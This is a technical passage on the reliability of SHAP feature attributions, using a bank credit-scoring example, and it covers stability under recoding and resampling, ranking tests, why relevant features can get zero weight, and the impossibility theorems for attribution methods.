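A decision tree's output can jump when an input changes slightly. Suppose a tree takes 10 points off an applicant's score if they earn less than 30 thousand and have missed payments, and few people in the background data meet either condition. For an applicant with missed payments and an income of 29,900, each of the two features gets an attribution of about −5. If the income is corrected to 30,100, both attributions become roughly zero, even though the payment history is the same. This accurately reflects the tree, because missed payments lower the score only when income is below 30 thousand.

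*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which methods that perturb the input, a family that includes LIME and SHAP, gave less consistent explanations after small input changes than gradient-based methods did. That finding alone doesn't show whether the inconsistency came from the explanation methods or the models. A better check is to change each input by a realistic measurement error and record both the attributions and the model's outputs, including its outputs with some features hidden, because the attributions can change even if the final score does not.

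### Recoding and grouping features

A bank can store age in years or in bands, and usually makes this choice for reasons unrelated to explanations. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) give an example from US census data. They kept the income model fixed and replaced one person's exact age with the median age of a band, and age fell from the most important feature to the fifth.

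Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows exactly what such recoding does. Let $q$ be the function that replaces each age with the midpoint of its band, and $B$ the background data. Then

$$\text{SHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{SHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

The left side is the explanation for a model that receives banded ages, and the right side is the explanation for the original model with a changed applicant and a changed background. The two are equal because Kernel SHAP takes each feature whole, either from the applicant or from a background row, so rounding before or after combining the features gives the same result. Recoding therefore changes both the input and the comparison group.

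The change can be large. With three bands of equal width, Patel's procedure replaced every age under about 41 with 29. The median change in age's attribution was 0.0215 on a probability scale, or about two percentage points, which was 59 times the change from rerunning Kernel SHAP on the original data. With ten equal-width bands, the median change was 0.0012, about three times the rerun noise. The ratio of 59 is so large mainly because the rerun noise was so small. That noise came from the choice of coalitions, and redrawing the 40 background rows would probably have made it larger. Still, comparing any change with the change from a rerun on unaltered data is a useful control, and it takes only a few extra runs.

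The recoding changed the predicted class for only 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people, depending on the bands. Checking that a new coding preserves accuracy therefore doesn't show that it preserves the explanations.

Someone could also choose the coding to hide a feature's importance. In the 2025 study, Hwang and colleagues imagined a vendor who gives an auditor the trained model and data the vendor has already processed. They searched for age bands that pushed age as far down the importance ranking as possible. The attributions still added up to the original decision for 88.6% of people in the income data with two bands and 94.6% with seven. On data about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

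An auditor can guard against this by running the bank's whole procedure, including the coding step, on the raw applications. For some people, the recoded data lead to a different decision, which would show that the coding had changed the model's input. The auditor can't make this comparison without the raw data. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies use a ten-item checklist to report the assumptions behind their attributions, and the coding of each feature belongs with those assumptions.

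Grouping features can also change the attributions of features outside the group. In the A, B, C example with 3 extra points when all three are known, the SHAP values are 5, 3 and 2. If the analyst treats A and B as one feature, SHAP splits those 3 points between two features instead of three. C then gets 2.5 and the group gets 7.5, although A and B's separate values add up to 8 and neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Adding up separate attributions therefore does not always give the same result as hiding the features together.

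This matters for categorical features such as occupation, which software often splits into one yes-or-no column per category. If Kernel SHAP hides those columns separately, it can create an applicant with two occupations, or none. Treating occupation as one feature avoids this and gives the reader one number instead of fifteen. An analyst who isn't sure whether the grouping matters can compute the values with and without it.

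### Why close features swap places

People often read a chart as a ranking, and rankings can be unstable when the values hardly move. Suppose two features have true attributions of −9.0 and −8.6, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of getting the order wrong is

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}}\right) \approx 0.29$$

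where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent runs would disagree about the order 41% of the time. A feature at −12 would almost never change places with either of them. Whether a ranking is stable depends on the gaps between the features as well as on the noise.

In Hwang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features for the FT-Transformer differed by at least one in 49% of comparisons between runs with random backgrounds. Almost none of the comparisons exceeded their threshold for a large change in the values, but that threshold was generous. Their formula puts it at about 0.125 for this dataset, while explanations from random background rows were on average no more than 0.010 away from those based on the full data.

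Patel found the opposite pattern. The values changed by much more than the rerun noise, but the median correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. But a single feature can change rank even when the correlation over the whole list is high. With three equal-width bands, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people.

The middle of a ranking tends to be the least stable part. Yuan and colleagues ranked features by their total importance across all patients and divided the list into quarters. Features in the top and bottom quarters stayed there more consistently than features in the middle two. This may be partly because a feature can leave a middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one.

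### Testing the top of the ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether the features at the top really belong there. An ordinary test of the leading feature against the runner-up would be too lenient, because the analyst picks the leader after seeing the estimates. Their test corrects for this. If the leader and the runner-up have the same standard error $\sigma$, and no third feature comes close, the p-value simplifies to

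$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the sizes of the two attributions, ignoring their signs. On the bank's chart, missed payments have a size of 12 and income has 9. With a standard error of 1 point, $p$ is 0.034, so missed payments pass as the most important feature at the 5% level. With a standard error of 1.5 points, $p$ rises to 0.16 and the chart shouldn't claim a winner.

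If the top-ranked feature passes, the same test compares the second feature with those ranked below it, and so on until a feature fails. A separate procedure checks only which features belong in the top group, not their order. This is often enough for a letter that lists the main reasons an applicant was refused.

An analyst might also keep sampling until the ranking passes a statistical test. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch makes it more likely that a ranking will pass because of noise, so Goldwasser and Hooker use a sequential test that accounts for the repetition. Their methods assume normal, independent estimates with known variances. Kernel SHAP's estimates aren't fully independent, since they share the same coalitions, but the tests were somewhat conservative in their experiments.

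A passing result accounts only for the noise included in the standard errors, so these should come from repeated runs with new background rows. It does not account for retraining or recoding, which change the values being ranked.

### A single score for reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in one framework, the Explanation Reliability Index. They make a small change, measure the average distance $\Delta$ between the old and new explanations, and convert it into a score:

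$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanation never moved. The changes include random noise in the input, an added near-copy of a feature, a later version of the model and the next step in a time series. They tested explanations on brain recordings (EEG), activity data from phones and Norwegian electricity demand. For SHAP, the distances were:

| Change | EEG | Activity | Electricity |
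|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Near-copy of a feature | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Later model | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| Next time step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A distance of 0.95 gives a score of 0.51, which Sengupta and colleagues treat as a serious failure. But they tested Deep SHAP, not Kernel SHAP, and some of their numbers are hard to interpret. A distance can't be negative, yet one in the activity data is −0.29, which would give a score above the maximum of 1. A method that assigns random attributions had smaller distances between time steps than SHAP did on all three datasets. Sengupta and colleagues designed the best-performing method to account for redundant features, and its distances are zero by construction.

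The score can also depend on units. If the bank's bars move by 1 point on a 100-point scale, an ordinary distance measure gives a score of 0.5. If the bank divides all its scores by 100, the same movement gives 0.99. Sengupta and colleagues found that other distance measures ranked the methods similarly, but a given score still has no fixed meaning.

Their axioms are also open to question. The axiom about small input changes gets its guarantee by assuming that the explanation varies smoothly. Exact SHAP values for the tree with the income threshold violate that assumption. The axiom about redundant features requires an explanation to stay the same when two copies of a feature become one. The metric for this axiom drops the duplicate's attribution instead of adding it to the other copy's. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, each copy has a SHAP value of one half and the merged feature has 1, so the metric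 counts a discrepancy even though the two halves add up to 1.

Under the axiom about model updates, models that behave similarly should have similar explanations. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ behave identically on real data but use different inputs. Marginal SHAP values violate the axiom because they correctly attribute each model's output to the input it uses.

### When an explanation should change

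An explanation that always gives every feature the same number is perfectly stable but useless. When Sengupta and colleagues tested such a method, it scored 1 for stability, but a linear model trained on its top features explained none of the variation in the outcome. Gradient-based attributions scored only 0.21 for stability over time, but a linear model trained on their top features explained 87% of the variation. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

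An explanation can be reliable even if its attributions change while the prediction stays the same. In the earlier example, the model returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and every combination is equally likely in the background data. For the input (1, 1), each feature gets 1/8. If the second input changes to 0, the output is still 1, but the attributions become 3/8 and −1/8. The prediction now depends entirely on the first input, and unchanged attributions would not have shown this.

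A fair test of stability would therefore compare changes in the explanation with changes in the model's outputs across coalitions. With the features and the background fixed, exact marginal SHAP values change only if some of those outputs change. When the goal is a comparison with all applicants, variation from randomly drawn background rows is sampling error, so the bank should reduce it or report its size.

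To deal with the other causes, the bank needs to keep records. If it retrains its model after refusing an applicant, the old and new charts can both be correct, but the applicant needs the old one. The bank can reproduce that chart only if it saved the model, the background rows and the feature coding along with the decision.

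## Why a feature that matters can get a small or zero weight

A zero bar on the bank's chart doesn't prove that the model ignored that feature. Under the null player axiom, a feature that never changes the value function gets zero, but a feature that changes it a great deal can also get zero or close to it. One cause is that correlated features divide the credit under the conditional rule. Sampling error can also hide a small value. Most of the causes below remain even under the marginal rule with every coalition evaluated.

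### Credit shared among many features

Suppose a model outputs 1 (refuse) for anyone with at least one of ten warning signs, and 0 otherwise. An applicant has all ten, and the chart compares this applicant with a reference applicant who has none. Whatever order the signs are revealed in, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other nine add nothing. Each sign comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a weight of 0.1, although any one of them would have been enough for a refusal.

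Now suppose the model refuses only people who have all ten signs. Whichever sign is revealed last adds the whole point, so each sign again gets 0.1. Clearing one sign would reverse this refusal but would change nothing in the first model. The attributions must add up to 1 in both models, so they shrink as the number of signs grows, however much each one matters.

Background data can make the shares far smaller. If each sign is present in half the background applicants, independently of the others, the first model refuses all but one in 1,024 of them. The base value is then 0.999, leaving about 0.001 to split among the ten signs, or 0.0001 each.

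### Values close to the average

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so it can be small because either factor is small. The bank's model awards half a point per thousand of income, so an applicant who earns 500 less than average gets −0.25 for income. Earning 20 thousand more would still add 10 points to the score. The SHAP value is small because the applicant's income is close to average, and it doesn't measure how much the model relies on income. If the comparison were with approved applicants, whose average income is 6 thousand higher than the overall average, the same person would get −3.25.

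This isn't true of every model. Suppose a model takes 20 points off for very small and very large loans, and half the applicants ask for one or the other. The average deduction is 10 points. Someone who asks for the average amount loses nothing, so loan size gets a weight of +10.

### Probability or log-odds

Many classifiers add up their evidence in log-odds, $z$, and then convert the total into a probability:

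$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The conversion is steep in the middle and flat at the ends:

| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises a probability of 0.982 only to 0.998. A feature that always adds 2 to the log-odds can therefore get very different attributions on the probability scale. If it is the only feature that differs from the reference applicant, it gets 0.38 when the reference is at 0.50 and 0.016 when the reference is at 0.982. If the reference is at 0.50 and a second feature adds 4 to the log-odds, the original feature contributes 0.38 when it is added before the second feature and 0.016 when it is added after it, so it gets the average, 0.20.

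A lender may care a lot about that 0.016. If $p$ is the probability of repayment, the chance of default has fallen sevenfold, from 1.8% to 0.25%. On the log-odds scale, the feature's attribution is 2 in all three cases.

By default, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library explains whatever number the model returns. A "logit" option converts the attributions into log-odds, but the library still averages the probabilities over the background rows first. If two background rows have log-odds of 0 and 6, their average probability is 0.749, which converts to log-odds of 1.09, but their average log-odds is 3. An analyst can get attributions for the model's own log-odds by passing the library a function that returns them.

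### Features that the software drops

The theorem behind Kernel SHAP requires a regression with no penalty on the coefficients, but Lundberg and Lee used a debiased lasso when they compared Kernel SHAP with other estimators in 2017. A lasso is a regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. A debiased lasso then refits the nonzero coefficients with a second regression that has no penalty.

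The zeros come from the shape of the penalty. For a single coefficient whose best value without a penalty is $b$, the lasso minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - b)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$$

Moving $\beta$ a small distance $\epsilon$ from zero toward $b$ reduces the first term by about $|b|\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\lambda\epsilon$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $|b|$, any move away from zero increases the sum, so the coefficient stays at zero. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a coefficient of 4 shrinks to 2.5 and a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.

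Favoring zero weights helps when a model uses few of its inputs. One of the two models in the 2017 comparison was a decision tree that used only 3 of its 100 inputs. The correct weight for the other 97 is zero, and a regression that favors zeros needs fewer coalitions to find the 3 that matter. But if more features matter than the software keeps, some that matter get a weight of zero.

The library's current default keeps ten features. Before version 0.47.0, it selected features only when the sample covered less than 20% of the possible coalitions, which with the default budget meant models with fourteen features or more, and a statistical criterion decided how many to keep. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) give 5 March 2025 as the release date of version 0.47.0 and don't list the new default among its changes. Someone who upgraded could have seen zeros appear in a chart even though the model,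 the data and their own code hadn't changed.

Suppose each of a model's twenty features takes one point off an applicant's score, so that every SHAP value is −1. By default, the software keeps only ten features. The attributions must still sum to −20, so the ten kept features get about −2 each and look twice as important as they are, while the other ten get zero and look unused. Which ten are kept depends on chance variation in the sample. More generally, when the regression includes every coalition, it divides the dropped features' SHAP values equally among the kept ones. Setting the option to "num_features(20)" keeps all twenty.

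### Effects that cancel

A feature can also get a weight of exactly zero because it raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others, and these changes cancel out. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1, whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$. The input to explain is (1, 1), and all four combinations are equally common in the background.

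| Known | Average output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Revealing $x_1$ first raises the average from 3/4 to 1. Revealing it second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. Hence

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\big) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

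When $x_1$ is 1, the output is always 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. Even so, $x_1$ gets a weight of 0 and $x_2$ gets all of the attribution.

How much of a coincidence is this? If a share $p$ of the background has $x_1 = 1$ and a share $q$ has $x_2 = 1$, independently, the same calculation gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \phi_2 = (1-p)(1-q)$$

Unless every background row has $x_1 = 1$, the first attribution is exactly zero only when $q$ is one half, but it is also small when $q is close to one half, because the effects still nearly cancel. With $p$ at one half and $q$ at 0.6, the attributions are −0.05 and 0.20, so feature 1 still looks minor. With $q$ at 0.9, they are −0.20 and 0.05, and feature 1 looks more important than feature 2.

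Critics of SHAP have been collecting such cases since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which describes functions where a feature that matters gets zero weight and one that doesn't matter gets a nonzero weight. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to Lipschitz continuous models, whose output can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in the input. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't rule the problem out, even if real models are smoother than small classifiers. These papers prove that such models exist but don't establish how often training produces one.

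### The argument from logic

The critics draw a much stronger conclusion than "zero doesn't mean unused". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.
2. A measure of importance should give zero to every irrelevant feature, and to no relevant one.
3. At (1, 1), feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant, but their SHAP values are 0 and 1/4.
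4. So SHAP values mislead people about which features matter.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that, when fixed at the applicant's values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if all the others stayed fixed. A feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, so an irrelevant feature, which belongs to neither, is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. In the example, feature 1 by itself is the only explanation of either type.

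The third step is arithmetic, and it is correct. The dispute is about the second.

To support its argument, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. SHAP builds on their work, and the example seems to contradict their claim. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds the practical concern that people who trust the scores will overlook important features and spend time on unimportant ones.

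### What the zero does mean

The example breaks the promise only if "influence" is meant in the critics' sense, in which feature 2 has none. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were paraphrasing the null player axiom, which is about the value function. Feature 2 does have influence in that sense and is not a null player, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4.

The axiom also doesn't imply that only null players get zero. Many people read a zero that way, and the example shows that they are wrong. The critics are right about this, even if one rejects their definition of relevance.

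*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that SHAP and logical relevance may measure different things. It replies that it would be baffling if SHAP values had some meaning that didn't mislead decision-makers. But Lundberg and Lee had already offered such a meaning when they said that SHAP values explain how to get from the base value to the prediction. Here the base value, which is the average output, is 0.75 and the prediction is 1, so the attributions divide up the difference of 0.25. Feature 1 adds 0.25 in one order and subtracts 0.25 in the other, which averages to zero, even though the feature guarantees the output.

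A SHAP chart will mislead someone who wants to know what made a result certain, in just the way the critics describe. It needn't mislead someone who wants to know why their score differs from the average, provided they know that a zero can be a sum of opposite effects. In the critics' papers, "misleading" only means breaking the rule in step 2. A calculation on a two-input model can't settle whether real decision-makers go wrong.

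### The corrected scores

The critics have changed their view of what causes the problem. In 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game* called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions shouldn't count. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blamed only the value function $v$ and kept the Shapley value. Their dispute with SHAP is therefore another disagreement about which $v$ to choose.

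Their replacement is

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, $x_1$ guarantees the output with or without $x_2$, and $x_2$ alone doesn't. Feature 1 adds 1 in both orders, so the corrected scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

The correction removes cancellation, because holding more features fixed can never undo a guarantee. It doesn't prevent shared credit from making weights small. If any one of ten warning signs is enough for refusal, every coalition except the empty one guarantees refusal, and each sign still gets 0.1.

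The bank's applicant scored 52 against an average of 70, and the bank refuses anyone under 60. To keep the calculation short, suppose each feature can take only two values, the applicant's and the average.

| | Missed payments | Income | Years in current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for the score | −12 | −9 | +3 |
| SHAP values for the refusal | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Corrected scores for the refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
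| Corrected scores for the exact score | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second row treats the decision as the output, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Missed payments alone lower the score to 58, enough for a refusal, while income alone lowers it only to 61, so income gets less than half as much credit. Yet changing either one to the average would lift this applicant past 60. The third row reflects this by giving each feature half the credit, since neither guarantees a refusal without the other. That is arguably the better answer for an applicant deciding what to work on.

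The last row is less helpful because every feature affects the exact score. The score is guaranteed to be 52 only when all three features are fixed, so each gets a third, no matter how many points it moved the score. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, and the corrected scores depend on its size. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show that job tenure worked in the applicant's favor. They add up to 1, not to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

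A set of features guarantees a refusal only if every combination of the other features' values leads to one, so a set that leads to refusal in 999 combinations out of 1,000 counts for no more than the empty set. These combinations can include ones that no applicant has. If the model allows a job tenure long enough to earn 11 points, missed payments and low income no longer guarantee a refusal, and tenure's corrected score rises from 0 to a third, even if no applicant has ever stayed in a job that long. The marginal rule also includes impossible applicants, but it averages over them, whereas a single one is enough to break a guarantee.

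For complex models, the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has the applicant's exact income, it contains no counterexample to the claim that income alone guarantees the refusal. If the applicant's value for every feature is unique in this way, all the features get equal scores regardless of the model. Exact matching causes the same failure under the conditional rule.

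Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with the SHAP library's on eleven datasets, giving both tools the same sampled inputs. Their measure of overlap depends mostly on the top three features, and identical top-five lists score about 0.97. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They describe the rankings as having "essentially no correlation", which fits the digits but not the irises. Two measures of different things will often disagree, so low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better. The SHAP values in this test came from other estimators in the library, not Kernel SHAP. The results also don't show how often a relevant feature got a value near zero.

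### Zero for every applicant

A feature whose contributions cancel for one applicant may still get credit for others. In the two-input example, feature 1 gets 1/2 at (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 0), so its average absolute SHAP value over the four inputs is 1/4. Scientists often compute this kind of average and discard the features for which it is small, but a feature can matter even when its average is zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) built a function whose output clearly depends on a feature that has a marginal SHAP value of zero at every point in the data.

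A smaller example works the same way. Let $f = x_1(1 - 4x_2)$, and let the data contain only three kinds of rows:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of data | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output equals $x_1$ on every real row, yet Kernel SHAP always gives $x_1$ an attribution of zero. This happens because it also runs the model on a combination that isn't in the data, $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 1$, for which the output is −3. When Kernel SHAP reveals $x_1 = 1$ before $x_2$, half the background rows supply $x_2 = 1$, and the average output falls from 0 to −1. When it reveals $x_1$ after $x_2$, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

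Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before running Kernel SHAP, then averaging the absolute SHAP values over the shuffled rows. Shuffling makes the hybrids into rows of the data, so they get explanations too. In the example, $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1) and +2 at (−1, 1), and its average absolute value rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature has a SHAP value of zero on every combination that shuffling could produce, it has no effect on the output for any of those combinations. Another theorem covers small averages, and it applies to Kernel SHAP's estimates even when they are not close to the true SHAP values.

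This makes it safe to discard a feature with a small average, but a feature with a large average may still be unnecessary. In the example, $x_2$ gets a large average on the shuffled data too, although $x_1$ alone determines the output on every real row.

### Checking a small weight

If a bar is exactly zero, the first check is whether the software dropped the feature during feature selection, which is easiest to test by running it again with all features kept. If the bar is small but not zero, its standard error shows whether it can be distinguished from zero. A second run on the log-odds or on the decision itself shows whether the output scale made the bar small, and comparing the applicant's value with the background average shows whether the value is simply typical.

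For cancellation and shared credit, it helps to look at what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. The library's default settings already include these coalitions for a model with twenty features, so the two numbers need no further runs of the model. In the examples above they are:

| Feature | Adds when first | Adds when last | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten signs, any one enough | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
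| One of ten signs, all needed | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Feature 1 at (1, 1) | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| A feature the model ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature can have a nonzero SHAP value even if it adds nothing when it is the first or last one added. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when at least three of its five features are known and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has a SHAP value of 0.2, because it changes the output only when it is added third.

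The most direct test for one applicant is to vary the feature over its realistic range, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. In the cancellation example, changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5. The test misses a feature when others can take its place, as with the ten warning signs, so it helps to edit related features together as well. If the output stays the same, the analyst can say that these edits don't affect this applicant's result. To say that the model never uses the feature, the analyst needs the shuffled data, with the library's feature selection turned off.

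## What a sum of feature effects leaves out

Lundberg and Lee's sickness score is 2 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, 5 for a patient with only a fever, and 0 for a healthy person. For the patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a SHAP value of +1 compared with the healthy person. If the cough cleared up, the score would rise from 2 to 5, though a doctor who sees two positive bars might expect it to fall.

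A simpler model that adds one point per symptom produces the same chart:

| | Sickness score | One point per symptom |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 5 | 1 |
| Cough only | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of each symptom | +1 | +1 |
| Change if the cough clears up | +3 | −1 |

A reader can't tell from this chart whether losing a symptom would raise or lower the score, because the same attributions are compatible with either result.

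A chart leaves out far more when the model has more features. Measured from the base value, a value function on $d$ features consists of $2^d - 1$ numbers, one for each coalition except the empty one, and the chart reduces them to $d$. For example, it reduces three numbers to two when there are two symptoms, and 1,048,575 numbers to twenty when there are twenty features.

A chart of feature effects for the sickness score leaves out the size of the interaction between the symptoms. Such a chart also leaves out the shape of each feature's own effect, which can mislead people even if the model has no interactions.

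### Local, but not a slope

Suppose the bank's applicant earns 30 thousand and wants to know whether earning 4 thousand more would help. The income bar is −9. Here are three ways the model could score income, all of which give the same chart:

| How the model scores income | Income bar | Effect of earning 4 thousand more |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point per thousand | −9 | +2 |
| 18 extra points above 40 thousand, which half of past applicants earn | −9 | 0 |
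| Falls by half a point per thousand from 28 to 36 thousand, then rises | −9 | −2 |

In each case, the bar is the points for this applicant's income minus the average points for income, so it doesn't depend on the slope at 30 thousand. In the third model, the points for incomes far from the applicant's can take whatever values give the required average.

SHAP explains one prediction, which is why people call it a local method, but it does so by running the model on inputs that may be very different from the one being explained. Lundberg and Lee measure closeness by which features are present or absent, not by how far their values move, so a hybrid that differs from the applicant only in income is close whether that income is 31 thousand or 300 thousand. The Shapley kernel gives each coalition the same weight as its complement, so the weighting doesn't favor close hybrids, and on average a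 hybrid takes half its features from somebody else.

These distant inputs are needed to explain why a score differs from the average, because most of the people in the average are not much like the applicant. But these inputs are a poor guide to how the score would change if the applicant's own situation changed a little.

The chart doesn't show where the decision boundary is either. To get from 52 to the cutoff of 60, the applicant would need to earn 16 thousand more under the first model, but only a little over 10 thousand more under the second.

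### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem affects any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its bars add up, as the efficiency axiom requires. Linearity corresponds to the additivity axiom, so if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution comes from its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

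The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. Under these conditions, a person who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves near an input can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing.

To make "random guessing" precise, suppose someone looks at the chart and answers yes or no to the question "would a slightly higher income raise the score?" Sensitivity is the chance of a yes when yes is correct, and specificity is the chance of a no when no is correct. Both refer to the worst case among the models for which that answer is correct. The theorem states that, for any way of turning attributions into answers,

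$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the chart and answers yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which already add up to 1.

For Kernel SHAP, the three income models contain most of the proof. If a model is a sum of one function per feature, and $g$ is the function for income, the SHAP value of an income $x$ is

$$\phi = g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

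where $X$ is the income of a random background applicant. We can choose $g$ near $x$ to rise, fall or stay flat, then adjust it at distant incomes until the average gives the required $\phi$. So there is a model in which a higher income helps and another in which it doesn't, with identical charts. Someone who answers yes to this chart with probability $h$ does so for both models. Sensitivity is then at most $h$ and specificity at most $1-h$.

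The result applies to recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would alter the decision in the person's favor, and to detecting spurious features, which the model shouldn't rely on. An auditor might want to know whether the score responds to small changes to one of this applicant's features. Only the first income model responds to such changes in income, but the income bar is −9 for both models.

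### How far the theorem reaches

Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their summary is less precise than the theorem, which concerns what people can infer about a model from complete and linear attributions.

The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class and doesn't establish how often training produces models like the third one in the table. If the bank can show that its model is linear, an applicant who earns less than average can infer from a negative income bar that they will gain from earning more.

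The proof also needs background data that differ from the applicant. It adjusts the model at distant incomes, which changes the average only if some background applicants have those incomes. If everyone in the background earned between 29 and 31 thousand, the bar would depend only on the model's behavior in that range. A background of very similar people would therefore make SHAP more local, but the bank might have few such people in its data, and the chart would no longer explain the difference from the average applicant.

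Another condition is that the feature can change by small amounts. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so in a model without interactions, the sign of its SHAP value correctly shows whether switching it would raise or lower the output, as long as both values occur in the background data. But SHAP values for the sickness score still mislead, even though all its features are yes-or-no, because those features interact. The theorem covers the marginal version of SHAP, which is Kernel SHAP's default.

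Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on recourse and spurious features with eight datasets. They advise people to define their task concretely before choosing a method, because once the task is defined, running the model many times can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, running the model once with an income of 34 thousand answers the applicant's question, which the default chart for the twenty-feature model doesn't answer even after 208,800 runs.

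Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results to other kinds of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider all the models the bank could have used that give the applicant the same prediction as its actual model. An explanation rules out some of these models, and they call it informative if the remaining set is less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is higher the better the functions in a set can fit random labels.

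By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. A very deep tree can split the inputs into tiny regions, so it can behave almost arbitrarily on most inputs and still produce the same SHAP values by compensating on a few others. Slopes are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and so are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision.

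The developer can make an explanation informative by disclosing more about the model or by showing that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input. For example, if the bank guaranteed that a higher income never lowers the score, the applicant could rule out the third income model.

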